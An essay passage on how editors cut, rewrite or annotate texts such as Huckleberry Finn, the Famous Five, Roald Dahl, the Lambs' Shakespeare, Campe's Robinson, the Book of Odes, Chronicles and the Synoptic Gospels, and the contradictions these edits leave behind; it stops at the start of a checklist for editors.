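Critics attacked the edition before it was out. Thomas Wortham, another Twain scholar, compared Gribben to Bowdler in Publishers Weekly's *Upcoming NewSouth Huck Finn Eliminates the N Word* (2011). He argued that the edited book would not lead children to ask why a boy like Huck uses such language. A blogger quoted by The Book Haven (2011) thought the relief Gribben saw in his listeners was a sign that the substitution was a bad idea. The Book Haven also quotes the novelist Lorrie Moore's suggestion that the novel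 be taught in college courses rather than altered.

Gribben replied in Publishers Weekly's *Trouble on the Raft* (2011) that critics wrote as if he were withdrawing the original, when he was offering an optional edition with a small print run. He said it was absurd to think that one substitution had removed all the racism from a novel about slavery. Both points are fair, and the second also shows how little the edit could do. Fishkin (2026) reports in *Can Literature Come to the Rescue When History Is Under Siege* that school challenges to the book have often been as much about Jim himself as about the slur. Students at the University of Massachusetts protested in 1966 that they found him "embarrassing", and in 1994 a Texas state senator said parents did not see him as a positive role model.

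Fishkin thinks these readers are mistaken, and that Jim is an admirable man whom Huck fails to see clearly. But replacing a word won't answer an objection to Jim himself. In University of Virginia's *What's new about Mark Twain's "Adventures of Huckleberry Finn"?*, Stephen Railton, who edited a rival edition with Twain's wording intact, points to the ending, in which Huck and Tom Sawyer stage an elaborate escape for Jim when he is already free. Railton says this treats the freeing of a Black man as a burlesque joke. An editor would have to write a different ending to remove that.

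The edition drew a lot of publicity for its size. According to Gribben's *The N-Word Controversy* (2023), the Wall Street Journal counted more than 55,000 posts about it on Twitter and Facebook in four days, about seven for every copy in the first printing of 7,500. NewSouth soon published an original-text edition too, which University of Georgia Press' *Mark Twain's Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (2012) lists under the same imprint.

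The best evidence about readers comes from Gribben's own classroom. *Companion Novels HF and TS Available in Translated Dialect Editions* (Gribben, 2025) reports that he taught the novel to about 1,200 students in his last years in Alabama, and that 80 percent chose the NewSouth text. Black students' attendance also improved on the days he taught it. The students were choosing their own professor's edition, so the figure probably overstates its appeal, but they knew what he had changed and most apparently did not mind.

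Even Gribben thought the edition left some problems unsolved. Jim's speech was still hard to read, and students could be discouraged that the only dialogue they couldn't understand belonged to Black characters. Gribben and Irene Wong have since produced another version that simplifies the dialect.

### The Famous Five

Enid Blyton's Famous Five books, about the adventures of four children and a dog, began in 1942. They were still selling more than half a million copies a year in 2010, according to The Bookseller's *Enid Blyton lingo gets update*. But Chorion, which owned the Blyton brand, found that dated language put many parents off, and said tests with children had shown that the parents were right almost everywhere. So the publisher, Hodder Children's Books, revised the dialogue.

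Many of the changes only modernized the wording. "She must be jolly lonely" became "She must get lonely", and "mother and father" became "mum and dad". Hodder's publishing director, Anne McNeil, said the aim was to make the books "timeless" rather than modern, and that the editors had added no slang.

Other changes went further. *Five Go Back to Blyton* (Sherine, 2016) notes that George, a girl who wishes she were a boy, now needs "a good talking to" instead of "a good spanking", which changes how adults in the stories treat children. Anne, a more conventional girl, originally says that she likes pretty frocks and loves her dolls, "and you can't do that if you're a boy". The editors cut that last clause, presumably to remove a stereotype, but it was Anne's reason for being glad to be a girl. Without it, she is only listing things she likes. Sherine thinks the cut turned a poignant line into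 a throwaway one.

In 2016 Hodder's parent company, Hachette, abandoned the revised text and conceded that it had been "very unpopular". According to Sherine, this was because the editors had stripped out the charm. Summerfield of the Enid Blyton Society, quoted by The Hans India (2016), said that the editors had sometimes reduced paragraphs of six to eight lines to a single sentence. That is hard to reconcile with Hodder's assurance that the narrative was "largely untouched". *Five Get into Gender Trouble*, a doctoral thesis comparing the editions, also questions the publisher's claim to have altered the books "sensitively and carefully".

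It isn't clear who disliked the new text. Hodder kept the unchanged books on sale beside the revised ones, as Brandora's *This Summer Hodder Bring Enid Blyton's Famous Five* (2010) announced, so buyers had a choice. Chorion had tested the new text on children, but adults who remembered the originals probably did much of the choosing. In Bhattacharji Rose's *Interview with Thomas Abraham, MD, Hachette India on publishing Enid Blyton's books*, Abraham aptly likened the reaction to the backlash against New Coke, which had also done well in tests.

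Hachette continued to edit Blyton's books. According to the official Blyton site's page on *The Magic Faraway Tree*, Hodder made "minor editorial amendments" to that series in 2020–21.

### Roald Dahl

In February 2023 the children's publisher Puffin confirmed that it had revised many of Roald Dahl's books after a review of about three years. The Telegraph found hundreds of changes. iiab.live's *Roald Dahl revision controversy*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, shows many of the changes beside the original wording.

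Many of the changes do no harm to the story. "Queer" in the sense of "strange" became "strange", and "policemen" became "police officers". Some are pointless, such as changing Mr Twit's insult to his wife from "ugly old cow" to "ghastly old shrew". At least one uses the wrong word. The editors seem to have avoided "white" even for a frightened face, so in *James and the Giant Peach* they changed James from "white with horror" to "agog with horror", although "agog" means eager or excited.

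A few changes affect characters. In *Fantastic Mr Fox*, one of the foxes' sons becomes a daughter, which doesn't affect the plot. Another edit does more harm, to a conversation between two trapped animals. In the original, one despairs because his wife is too weak to dig, and Mr Fox replies that his own wife is just as weak and yet is preparing a feast. The editors removed both wives' weakness, perhaps because it looked like a stereotype. Mrs Fox still cooks, but she no longer gets credit for doing it while exhausted.

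Puffin also added a lesson to *The Witches*, whose narrator warns children that witches are bald and wear wigs. Index on Censorship's *Censoring Roald Dahl is not the answer, just a problem* (2023) quotes the new sentence, which explains that women might wear wigs for plenty of other reasons and that "there is certainly nothing wrong with that". The addition is true and kind, but the narrator saying it is trying to make children suspicious of women in wigs.

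Leszkiewicz (2023) argues in *Roald Dahl's books are nasty by nature* that edits like these can't change the spirit of the books. Dahl states outright in *The Twits* that ugly thoughts make a face ugly, and he deliberately made his bad characters look as bad as they are. The argument seems right for the villains, because their looks are part of how Dahl judges them, and removing the word "fat" doesn't change that.

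It is less true of the racist material, where a larger replacement did change something. When *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* came out in 1964, the workers in Willy Wonka's factory, the Oompa-Loompas, were African "pygmies". The Conversation's *Roald Dahl* recounts that the civil rights organisation NAACP objected and that Dahl agreed in 1973 to a revision that gave them white skin. His American publisher denied that this was censorship and called it "trying to be 'good people'". Fifty years later Puffin's editors cut part of that replacement, a description of an Oompa-Loompa with "rosy-white" skin.

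The company that manages Dahl's rights defended the 2023 changes as "small and carefully considered", and said it wanted all children to go on enjoying the books. The novelist Salman Rushdie called them "absurd censorship". Jemimah Steinfeld, writing for Index on Censorship, accepted that parents may skip or reword things for their own children, as she did herself, but denied that a publisher has the same right, especially when the author can't consent. Dahl had told his publishers not to change a single comma, yet Leszkiewicz notes that he often accepted his editors' changes. Burge points out in *From Roald Dahl to Ian Fleming, how do we 'publish the problematic'* that publishers have altered texts for centuries and that it is hard to say which version is the true original.

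Four days after the announcement, Puffin said it would also publish the older texts, as the Roald Dahl Classic Collection. Burge expected the uproar to make Puffin even more money, since the company would now be selling both versions.

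## Retelling the whole story, or keeping it and adding commentary

Wilhelm Grimm and Dahl's publishers had to fit new wording to old, and much of the damage to sense occurred where the two met. An editor can avoid this by retelling the whole story, which leaves little of the old wording to conflict with the new. Another way is to leave the text unchanged and add commentary that tells readers how to interpret it.

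### The Lambs' *Tales from Shakespear*

Charles and Mary Lamb worked on *Tales from Shakespear* at the same table. In an 1806 letter, Mary told a friend that she took snuff while Charles groaned and said he could make nothing of it. According to the catalogue record for the 1807 edition, Charles wrote six tragedies and Mary wrote the other fourteen tales. The first printings named only Charles. Yarn says this was to avoid bad publicity about Mary, who had killed their mother during a psychotic episode.

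Charles usually kept one plot, sorted the characters into good and bad, and commented on them as he went. *King Lear* has two plots. In one, Lear gives his kingdom to his flattering daughters, Goneril and Regan, and banishes the honest one, Cordelia. In the other, Edmund, the Earl of Gloucester's illegitimate son, turns his father against his loyal brother, Edgar. Charles dropped nearly all of the second plot, but he needed Edmund, because their rivalry over him leads to the deaths of Goneril and Regan, and he arranges Cordelia's death. So Charles introduced Edmund near the end, as the son of the "late" earl, and explained in passing that he had cheated his brother of the title. A child who doesn't know the play has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Bowdler couldn't have made this change, because it required writing new sentences.

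Shakespeare lets Edmund argue that the world has treated him badly because of his birth, and some readers half agree. Charles calls him the bad earl and gives him no defence. Skinner, who compares the two Lambs' methods in detail, concedes that such simplification may prejudice children when they come to the plays. It also teaches less, because the child learns that a wicked man did wicked things but not how a grievance might lead someone to do them.

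Charles's commentary could be stranger than anything he cut. When Hamlet rages at his mother for marrying his father's murderer, Charles explains that children should treat their parents' faults tenderly, but that a son may speak harshly about great crimes if he means it for her good. Hamlet has just killed Polonius, a courtier hiding in the room, which Charles puts down to "unfortunate rashness" before soon moving on. He also calls every hour that Hamlet delays his revenge a sin, so a child who took the commentary to heart would learn to be gentle with his parents but also to see killing for revenge as a duty.

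Mary kept more of the plays and commented less. She begins *The Merchant of Venice* by calling the moneylender Shylock hard-hearted and saying that all good men disliked him. But she then gives readers evidence to question that introduction. Shylock describes at length how the merchant Anthonio has spat on him and called him a dog, and Anthonio answers that he is likely to do it again.

Where she could, she also cut whatever depended on the material she removed. Like Bowdler, she left out Caliban's wish to rape Miranda in *The Tempest*, but she also removed his later dealings with the drunken butler, so nothing in her version refers back to the missing motive.

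Scholars disagree about what she wanted to teach, and her surviving letters don't settle the question. Skinner cites Jean Marsden, who thinks Mary removed the rough humour to encourage modesty and gentleness in girls, and Erica Hateley, who thinks the tales prepared girls to please their fathers and marry well. Miranda, who hardly speaks, fits both theories, but Skinner objects that they don't explain Portia, who disguises herself as a man and wins Anthonio's case in court.

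In their preface, reprinted in the 1909 edition of *Tales from Shakespeare*, the Lambs say they used Shakespeare's own words wherever they could, but that turning his verse into prose too often destroyed its beauty. They call the tales "faint and imperfect stamps" of his image. The tales also lose the theatrical form of the plays, as Prince points out in *Illustration, Text, and Performance in Early Shakespeare for Children*. No one has to act the characters, and the reader gets every speech through a narrator.

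In 1808 the *Critical Review* ranked the book above all the others it had compared for teaching children, and the *Gentleman's Magazine* recommended it for readers too young to appreciate the plays. By the second edition, an advertisement offered it less to "mere children" than to young ladies approaching womanhood. Publishers kept reissuing the 1807 text unaltered through the nineteenth century. The most hostile later critic was Noel Perrin, the historian of expurgation, who according to Skinner found some charming prose in it but nothing of educational value.

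In their preface, the Lambs said they wanted the tales to make children wish they were old enough to read the plays, which they expected to do more than the tales to strengthen virtue. None of these critics judged the tales by whether they led children to the plays. Ninety years of reprints show that parents kept buying the tales, but not how many children went on to read Shakespeare.

### Campe's *Robinson*

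Joachim Heinrich Campe, a German educator, made larger changes to Daniel Defoe's *Robinson Crusoe* (1719). The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau had recommended the novel for a boy's education, provided somebody cut everything except the part set on the island. Campe's *Robinson der Jüngere* (*Robinson the Younger*, 1779–80) largely follows this advice, but it also reworks the plot to teach what he wanted children to learn.

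*Taming Travel and Disciplining Reason* (Apgar, 2008) shows how thoroughly Campe reworked Defoe's story. Defoe's hero salvages tools from his ship, but Campe's arrives with only the clothes he is wearing, so that readers can see how helpless a person is alone and how much thought and effort can achieve. He then gets a companion, Freitag (Defoe's Friday), to show the value of company. He gets European tools last, from another wreck, after he has learned to do without them. He carves the words "industry and moderation" over the entrance to his cave.

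Defoe's Crusoe comes home rich, and Campe worried that a child might reasonably conclude that running away to sea can make you rich. He therefore had Robinson shipwrecked again on the way home to Hamburg. Robinson arrives as poor as he left, and he and Freitag spend the rest of their lives making tables. The narrator suggests that Providence may have arranged the second shipwreck so that Robinson's wealth would not tempt some thoughtless young person to copy him.

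A retelling may show no break between old and new wording and still contradict the world it describes, as Campe's does. In his version, the second wreck carries coffee beans, which Robinson refuses as a harmful luxury. Apgar notes that the story takes place at the end of the sixteenth century, well before coffee reached Europe. Campe was writing when German states were losing money on imported coffee and trying to restrict it, and he put this lesson from his own day into a story set two centuries earlier.

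The whole book is written as a conversation. A father tells the story over several evenings while children interrupt, guess what Robinson will do next, and get explanations. When they start to think living alone sounds easy, he has them count the people needed to make a mattress.

Campe's version was widely read by children. *Robinson Crusoe als Kinder- und Jugendlektüre* (Ewers, 2022), a survey of research on the novel as children's reading, reports that the 117th authorised edition of Campe's version came out in 1894. In France, his version had fifteen editions between 1780 and 1800, compared with nine for Defoe's. It did less well in England, and in both countries *The Swiss Family Robinson* overtook it early in the nineteenth century.

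Wilhelm von Humboldt, whom Campe had once tutored, travelled with him in 1789 and wrote in his diary that Campe talked endlessly about what was useful and had very little feeling for the beautiful, or even for the true and the deep. The book partly supports this criticism. The island loses some of its wildness when a man there refuses a cup of coffee for the good of the German economy.

Yet the story kept its appeal. Ewers draws on the scholar Rüdiger Steinlein, who thinks children enjoyed it because it let them imagine breaking with their parents and living without them. Campe had to keep that pleasure or lose his readers, so he argued for staying at home through a story that made leaving attractive. No one measured whether the argument or the attraction made the stronger impression on readers.

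There is better evidence that readers accepted the teaching scenes. Campe based the listening children on real pupils, and when one of them, by then an adult, stopped in Bückeburg in 1812, a crowd of schoolchildren gathered to see "the real Johannes". Adults liked the scenes less. German critics often disparaged them, and later adapters largely removed them, so children got Campe's plot without the conversations meant to control its effect.

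### Plato cuts Homer, Plutarch teaches the reader

Campe's talkative father both tells the story and comments on it. The dispute over whether commentary is enough, without retelling the story, is much older and began over Homer.

In the third book of the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates go through Homer and strike out passages. One of the first is the ghost of Achilles saying he would rather be a poor man's hired labourer on earth than king of all the dead. Socrates cuts it because the city's future soldiers must not learn to fear death. He admits that the lines are good poetry, which he thinks makes them more dangerous to hear.

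Plutarch, writing about five centuries later, thought this was the wrong remedy. He recalls Lycurgus, a legendary king who tried to stop his people's drunkenness by destroying the country's vines. Plutarch says it would have been wiser to put a well beside each vine. The water stands for the reader's judgement, which a teacher can train without removing anything from the poem.

Much of the training consists of comparison. In the *Iliad*, both Achilles and the troublemaker Thersites accuse King Agamemnon of taking more than his share of the plunder. Achilles speaks of towns the Greeks capture together, if Zeus allows it, while Thersites talks of prisoners he himself might bring in. A pupil who notices the difference learns from Homer's own wording to prefer modesty to boasting.

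Plutarch also says, in a passage translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *Not Learning How to Read Will Corrupt You* (2017), that a young man should not invent clever justifications for bad actions, but should remember that poetry imitates imperfect people. Charles Lamb's defence of Hamlet is a justification of this kind.

Plutarch did not always take his own advice. Homer says that Agamemnon accepted a fine mare from a rich man who wanted to stay at home instead of fighting at Troy. This looked like a bribe to Plutarch's readers, but he replies, citing Aristotle, that a good mare is worth more than a coward. A pupil could use this clever justification, too, to excuse almost any corrupt official.

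Plutarch even saw some value in rewritten lines, and encouraged teachers to invent more. When a character in a play by Euripides asked what is shameful if the doer does not think it so, the Athenian audience was in uproar, and the philosopher Antisthenes at once replied that a shame is a shame, whatever anyone thinks. The Stoic Cleanthes turned a couplet advising people to spend money on their friends and their health into one about wasting it on harlots and ruining the body.

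Plutarch's practice differs from patching, though it seems to put him on Plato's side. He quotes the original every time and sets the correction beside it. His pupil hears the bad line and an answer to it, and can judge between them, whereas a reader of the revised Famous Five saw only the replacement.

Plutarch also recorded a correction that went wrong. The poet Theognis had advised a man to escape poverty even by throwing himself into the sea or off a cliff. The Stoic Chrysippus changed only one word, replacing "poverty" with "wickedness". In *De Stoicorum repugnantiis*, an essay on the Stoics' contradictions, Plutarch points out that the new line recommends death as an escape from vice, although Chrysippus had condemned Plato for saying that it was better not to live than to live viciously.

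### Love songs with a moral: the Book of Odes

Commentary leaves every word in place, but it can change what readers think the text means. The *Book of Odes*, a Confucian classic also known as the *Classic of Poetry*, shows how large that change can be. It includes 160 short songs called "Airs". Most have no stated author or occasion, and many sound like courtship songs.

The Mao commentary, probably from the second century BCE, gave the songs political and historical meanings. The first song, "Fishhawks", is about a man's longing for a young woman, but the commentator says it is about the virtue of the queen. According to Kern's *Lost in Tradition* (2010), the commentary treats the first twenty-five Airs as praise for the early royal house of Zhou, and twenty of the twenty-one from the state of Zheng as criticism of that state's rulers.

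Older readings have since come to light. One is in a bamboo manuscript from around 300 BCE, which the Shanghai Museum acquired after it turned up on the Hong Kong antique market in 1994. Its commentator openly accepts that "Fishhawks" is about desire, and says the poem uses sexual attraction to illustrate proper behaviour. A silk manuscript from a tomb closed in 168 BCE has a fuller version. Its argument is that a man with such strong desires would not satisfy them beside his parents, even under threat of death, and that propriety begins with this restraint.

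These early commentators did roughly what Plutarch recommended. They took a passage that might embarrass a teacher, admitted what it was about, and drew a lesson from it. The Mao commentator avoided the embarrassment by saying the song was about something else. His reading remained the accepted one for far longer, perhaps because the Airs contain so little detail that almost any story will fit them. Kern writes that the commentaries obscured the text for most of its history.

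But the original words were still there to be read, and in the twelfth century the philosopher Zhu Xi concluded that dozens of the Airs were what they appeared to be, songs about elopements and secret meetings. This conflicted with the tradition that Confucius had edited the collection and found no evil in its thinking. Zhu Xi answered that the reader's thinking, rather than the songs', had to be free of evil. He thought good songs would encourage the reader's better feelings and bad ones would serve as a warning.

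Wang Bo, a thirteenth-century scholar in Zhu Xi's tradition, went further and proposed deleting about thirty of the songs. He could not believe that Confucius had kept them, and argued that later scholars must have put them back after the Qin dynasty burned the books. Nobody had needed to cut the songs while readers accepted the Mao explanations, but the case for cutting returned once Zhu Xi had discredited those explanations.

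Wang Bo's proposal failed, and the songs stayed in the classic. Zhang writes in *A Comparison Between Chinese and Japanese Reception of Zhu Xi's Theory of "Licentious Poetry"* that Zhu Xi's view remains one of the most debated topics in the study of the *Odes*. Chinese scholars rejected the Mao commentary in the twentieth century, but Kern notes that they soon put the Airs to a new political use by reading them as the voices of common people suffering under feudalism.

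Later readers can therefore undo commentary, which gives it a great advantage over cutting and rewriting. Zhu Xi could challenge the Mao reading because he had the songs in front of him. A child who owned only the 1857 "Rapunzel" could not recover the 1812 version from it.

### Rousseau's objection

Rousseau doubted that explaining a story helped young children. In *Emile* (1762), a treatise on education told as a story about one boy, he discusses the fables of Jean de La Fontaine, which French children learned by heart. In one, a fox flatters a crow into singing, so that it drops its cheese. La Fontaine states the moral outright, that flatterers live at the expense of those who listen to them. Rousseau says that children laugh at the crow and take a liking to the fox. La Fontaine probably makes this worse by having the fox deliver the moral after he has got the cheese.

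Rousseau found the same thing in other fables. The one about the ant who refuses food to an idle cicada is supposed to teach thrift, but he thinks it teaches children to refuse and mock the person who asks. In another, a hungry wolf envies a well-fed dog until he notices the mark of its collar. Rousseau remembered a little girl who cried bitterly over this fable, which adults had been using to lecture her on obedience. It took them some time to find out that she felt collared like the dog and was crying because she was not the wolf.

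He had a theory to defend, and his evidence is a handful of his own observations, which he did not test on other children. But the mechanism he proposes is plausible, and it applies well beyond fables. If children choose whom to identify with, and usually choose the character who wins, a moral at the end comes too late because they have already taken sides. Campe seems to have understood this better than La Fontaine, since he took away Robinson's money instead of relying on the narrator to condemn it.

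The best reply to Rousseau is that the adults, who had misjudged the fable's effect on the girl, discovered their mistake by asking and could then have talked to her about it. His examples count against reciting a fable and stopping there, but much less against the teaching Plutarch described, in which an adult asks what the pupil made of the story and responds to that. Rousseau himself allowed fables later in the boy's education. He says that a youth who has been taken in by a flatterer will understand the crow perfectly well, and he wanted the printed morals removed so that such a reader could work them out.

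This reply depends on having somebody there to ask. The Lambs expected older brothers to explain the hard parts, and Campe intended his book for adults to read aloud, with the father in the story as their model. Neither the Lambs nor Campe could make sure that people used their books this way. A printed note gives every reader the same explanation, including readers who already identify with the fox.

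## How edits leave contradictions in a story

The events in a story depend on one another, so cutting or rewriting one part can make the rest nonsensical. Commentary avoids this risk because it leaves the story as its author wrote it.

If an editor removes an event, the later events it caused lose their explanation, which is why Bowdler kept the pregnancy in *Measure for Measure*. Editors more easily overlook the passages that prepare for an event. Suppose an author makes a man miss his train in chapter two so that he will meet a murderer on the platform. If the editor cuts only the murderer, the man still misses his train, but this no longer serves a purpose in the story.

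Characters also talk about the past, so a reference to the missing event may turn up two hundred pages later in a quarrel or a family tree. Searching for a name will find some of these references but will miss a line like "after what you did to him".

Editors also overlook things, and knowing the original probably makes this worse, because an editor who remembers a deleted scene can fill it in from memory without noticing that it is missing from the page. The unexplained twins in the 1857 "Rapunzel" may be an oversight of this kind.

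### David without Bathsheba

The Bible covers King David's reign twice, first in Samuel and the opening of Kings, and again in Chronicles. Oxford University Press' *Retelling the Story of David 1–2 Chronicles and Psalms* suggests that Chronicles dates from the fifth or fourth century BCE, though some scholars put it earlier. Its unknown author, whom scholars call the Chronicler, does not mention the most notorious episode of the reign.

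In 2 Samuel 11, David sends his general Joab to besiege Rabbah, the Ammonite capital, and stays in Jerusalem. From his roof he sees Bathsheba, the wife of his soldier Uriah, bathing. He sends for her and sleeps with her. When she becomes pregnant, he calls Uriah back from the siege, hoping that Uriah will spend a night at home and pass for the father. Uriah refuses to sleep in his own bed while his comrades are camping in the field. David then sends him back with a letter telling Joab to put him where the fighting is worst, and Uriah is killed. David marries Bathsheba, the prophet Nathan condemns him, and the child dies. Bathsheba later gives birth to Solomon. The narrator returns to Rabbah only after this, when Joab has almost taken the city and sends for David to complete its capture.

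The Chronicler deals with the same campaign in three verses.

| | 2 Samuel 11–12 | 1 Chronicles 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The army leaves | David sends Joab (11:1) | Joab leads the army out (20:1) |
| David's whereabouts | He stays in Jerusalem (11:1) | He stays in Jerusalem (20:1) |
| Bathsheba, Uriah and Nathan | 11:2–12:25 | Nothing |
| Joab's attack on Rabbah | He takes the royal quarter (12:26) | He demolishes the city (20:1) |
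| David's journey | Joab sends for him, and he brings the rest of the army (12:27–29) | Nothing |
| The crown | David takes it (12:30) | David takes it (20:2) |
| The end of the campaign | David and the army return to Jerusalem (12:31) | David and the army return to Jerusalem (20:3) |

In Chronicles, David stays in Jerusalem while Joab destroys a city on the other side of the Jordan. In the next verse David takes the crown from the head of that city's king, and in the verse after that he returns to Jerusalem, although Chronicles has no account of him leaving.

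The remark that David stayed at home is like the missed train. In Samuel it explains how he came to be on his roof, but Chronicles keeps the remark and omits the story that follows. The clergyman Matthew Henry noticed this about three hundred years ago, and in *Matthew Henry's Commentary* he called the words "a hint only" of the missing story.

Omitting the journey is different. Joab's message and David's march take up three verses of Samuel and contain nothing scandalous, so the Chronicler could have dropped Bathsheba, kept those verses and had a coherent account. If he was working from Samuel, he cut more than he needed to remove the scandal, and the extra cut created the contradiction. The contradiction is small, and most readers probably assume that David travelled. A preacher on SermonIndex calls it "a seeming discrepancy" and resolves it by filling in the journey from 2 Samuel 12.

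Over David's reign as a whole, the Chronicler's story is much tidier. In Samuel, Nathan warns David that the sword will never leave his family. One of David's sons then rapes a half-sister, and another, Absalom, has the rapist killed and later rebels. Chronicles has neither the warning nor its fulfilment. Throntveit (2003), in *Was the Chronicler a Spin Doctor?*, points out that in Kings Solomon comes to the throne amid intrigue and assassination, but in Chronicles he has the support of David's other sons. A later remark in Kings that David always did right except in the matter of Uriah also has no counterpart in Chronicles.

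Traces of the story survive in the lists. Uriah still appears among David's warriors, as Theopolis Institute's *David's Pharaoh Moment* (2017) notes. The royal genealogy also names Bathsheba as Solomon's mother, with the Hebrew spelling Bath-shua, although the essay says she never appears in Chronicles. A reader who didn't know Samuel would have no reason to connect her with Uriah.

The lists also conflict with a much smaller change. In Samuel, David's predecessor Saul dies in battle with his sons, his armour-bearer and "all his men". Throntveit observes that the Chronicler changes this to "all his house". That leaves David with no rival from Saul's family, so the Chronicler omits the struggle that followed between the two families. But the genealogies just before the battle trace Saul's descendants for many generations.

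### Why the Chronicler left the episode out

A common explanation is that the Chronicler was protecting David's reputation. The German scholar Julius Wellhausen, whom Throntveit quotes, complained that David had become "a feeble holy picture, seen through a cloud of incense" in Chronicles. Throntveit answers that David still sins there. He orders a census that brings a plague on Israel, and he bears more of the blame for it than he does in Samuel. This is a good reply but not a decisive one, because the census story ends with David choosing the site of the temple. The temple mattered a great deal to the Chronicler, who therefore had a reason to keep that sin and none to keep the other.

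Bible Gateway's *David Defeats the Ammonites* doubts that the Chronicler was covering up the affair, because Bathsheba's name is still in the genealogy. It suggests that he wanted to show David as a warrior. In Samuel and Kings the affair helps to explain the trouble over the succession, but the Chronicler had no such trouble to explain. Bible Study Tools' *1 Chronicles 20 Footnotes* adds that a cover-up could work only on readers who had no access to Samuel. If the Chronicler expected his readers to know the older book, that would also explain why he left out David's journey to Rabbah.

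All these explanations assume that the Chronicler knew the Bathsheba episode. *The Troubles of David and his House* (Ho, 1994) recounts that until 1806 the standard critical view was that Samuel–Kings and Chronicles drew on a common source. W. M. L. de Wette then argued that the Chronicler had used Samuel–Kings itself, and most scholars have agreed with him since. *Life in Kings* (Auld, 2017) defends a new version of the older view, in which two sets of writers expanded the same shorter history in different directions. The story of Bathsheba would then be an addition to Samuel. The shorter history would already have jumped from Jerusalem to Rabbah, and a later writer would have used the king's unexplained idleness as an opening for the story.

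Small cross-references tie the chapters about David's troubles to the rest of Samuel. The account of how David captured Jerusalem, for instance, contains puzzling remarks about "the blind and the lame", which Auld's student Ho links to David's later kindness to Saul's lame grandson. Ho thought it practically impossible for an editor to remove such large blocks of text and catch every cross-reference. He found none of them in Chronicles, so he concluded that the Chronicler's source had never contained those chapters.

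Kalimi (2012), in *Kings with Privilege*, dismisses Auld's thesis as speculative. Ho's argument also seems to underrate the Chronicler. Many references to a story are in the chapters that tell it, so cutting those chapters removes them too, and a writer composing a new book can drop others without noticing. Still, the theory shows that an awkward passage proves little on its own. The jump to Rabbah could be the result of a cut, or a gap that somebody later filled.

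### Editorial fatigue

New Testament scholars face the same question about the Gospels of Matthew, Mark and Luke. The three share so many stories and so much wording that most scholars think some of the writers used the others' work. In *Fatigue in the Synoptics*, Goodacre (1998) looked for contradictions that would show who had copied whom. He calls them "editorial fatigue", a term he took from the scholar Michael Goulder. They arise when a writer retelling someone else's story makes a change near the beginning but later slips back into the source's version, which contradicts the change. Goodacre compares them to continuity errors in films.

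One of his examples is the death of John the Baptist. In Mark, Herod's wife wants John dead, but Herod protects him as a holy man, so he is deeply grieved when his wife's daughter asks for John's head. In Matthew's shorter version, Herod himself wants to kill John, yet he is still grieved when the girl makes her request. Matthew also first calls Herod by his correct title, tetrarch, but in the verse about his grief calls him "the king", as Mark does.

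Goodacre considers the feeding of the five thousand his best example. In Mark, the crowd is in a deserted place and it is getting late, so the disciples want Jesus to send the people to the villages to buy food. He feeds them by a miracle instead. Luke moves the scene to a city, Bethsaida, but the disciples still say "we are here in a desert place" and still want the crowd to look for food and lodging in the countryside. People in a city could have found supper nearby, so the miracle is no longer needed. Some later copyists changed "city" to "village" or "desert place", apparently because the setting bothered them too.

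Goodacre argues against the alternative explanation that Mark wrote last and tidied up the other two. He points out that in five of his six main examples, Matthew or Luke first differs from Mark in a way typical of his own writing, then agrees with Mark in a way untypical of it. Matthew, for instance, is careful about titles elsewhere, and calls Pilate "the governor" where Mark gives only his name. Goodacre found no similar pattern in Mark. The exception among the six is the feeding, because nobody has satisfactorily explained why Luke set it in Bethsaida.

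Akin, in *Editorial Fatigue and the Synoptic Problem*, objects to the word "fatigue" because it implies that we know the writer's state of mind. In another of Goodacre's examples, Jesus's family stand "outside" in Matthew, although Matthew has not put Jesus in a house. Akin points out that this supposed lapse comes within eight Greek words of the opening of Matthew's version of the scene, which is very early for a writer to be tired. That is fair, but Goodacre's argument works just as well if Matthew was merely careless.

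Akin's other, more serious objection is that a later writer would be most likely to notice and fix the most glaring contradictions, so these cannot show that the muddled version came second. A later writer might miss slighter contradictions, but scholars can more easily dispute that they are contradictions. Akin does believe that Mark wrote first, but on other grounds.

Several of the examples can be disputed in this way. Matthew says that Herod feared the people, who regarded John as a prophet, so Herod might well have wanted John dead and still been sorry to have to kill him in public. Goodacre faults Luke for having men climb onto a roof without first mentioning a house. In *Griesbach Rethought*, a thesis arguing that Mark could have written last, Dufvevind (2021) replies that a roof implies a house.

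Goodacre also used fatigue to argue that Luke had read Matthew, against the usual theory that both drew on a lost source known as Q. In his favourite example, a nobleman in Luke gives money to ten servants, but only three report back, and Luke calls the third "the other", as if there were only three. Matthew's version has three servants from the start. Hägerland (2019), in *Editorial Fatigue and the Existence of Q*, denies that such cases make Q improbable, partly because he finds a similar slip in Matthew. Garrow, in *Wanted other grounds for rejecting Matthew's use of Luke*, responds that this slip might equally mean that Matthew had copied Luke. So a slip may show that a writer was following a source but not which one.

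Which Gospel was written first hardly matters to anyone editing a story, because Luke puts the same crowd in a city and in a desert place either way.

### Readers who remember the old cause

An edited story can also contradict what a reader remembers, because someone who already knows the removed cause may keep using it to explain events. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect when a later correction has withdrawn the information.

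Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert of the University of Michigan had participants read a story about a warehouse fire as a series of short messages. An early message said that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. A later one said that the closet had been empty. When the experimenters asked about the fire, many participants still attributed it to the paint and gas.

According to Johnson and Seifert's *Memory and Discredited Information*, earlier researchers had considered this "an editing problem". In this view, readers draw conclusions from the false statement before the correction arrives and cannot trace and change them all afterwards, much as Luke failed to follow the consequences of moving the crowd. But in experiments that Johnson and Seifert published in 1994, participants who got the correction immediately relied on the paint and gas as much as those who got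 it later, who had presumably drawn more conclusions. So untraced conclusions cannot be the whole explanation.

The information's role in the story mattered more. In another experiment, Johnson and Seifert gave readers the same content either as a cause in the account or as an incidental mention. Readers used it in their inferences when it explained something, even after a correction, but not when it was incidental. In the 1994 experiments, participants relied on the discredited cause much less when the correction came with evidence of a different cause, such as arson. Taking away a cause apparently leaves people with an event they can't explain, and they prefer a discredited explanation to none.

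Later researchers have also found the effect. Connor Desai (2018) writes in *(Dis) continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation* that misinformation can often have a lasting effect on people's causal inferences even after an unambiguous correction.

These experiments used factual reports, and people who edit stories seldom say that the old version was false. The Chronicler, for example, never denies that David slept with Bathsheba. But the remedy probably works for stories too, at least for readers who know the original. If an editor removes the reason for a quarrel, a plausible new reason helps both those readers and new ones. Without it, readers who know the original will keep supplying the old reason, and new readers will find the quarrel unexplained.

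### What an editor must change along with an event

Anyone who removes or alters an event should check the following, most carefully in the later pages, where Goodacre's examples suggest that old versions tend to reappear.

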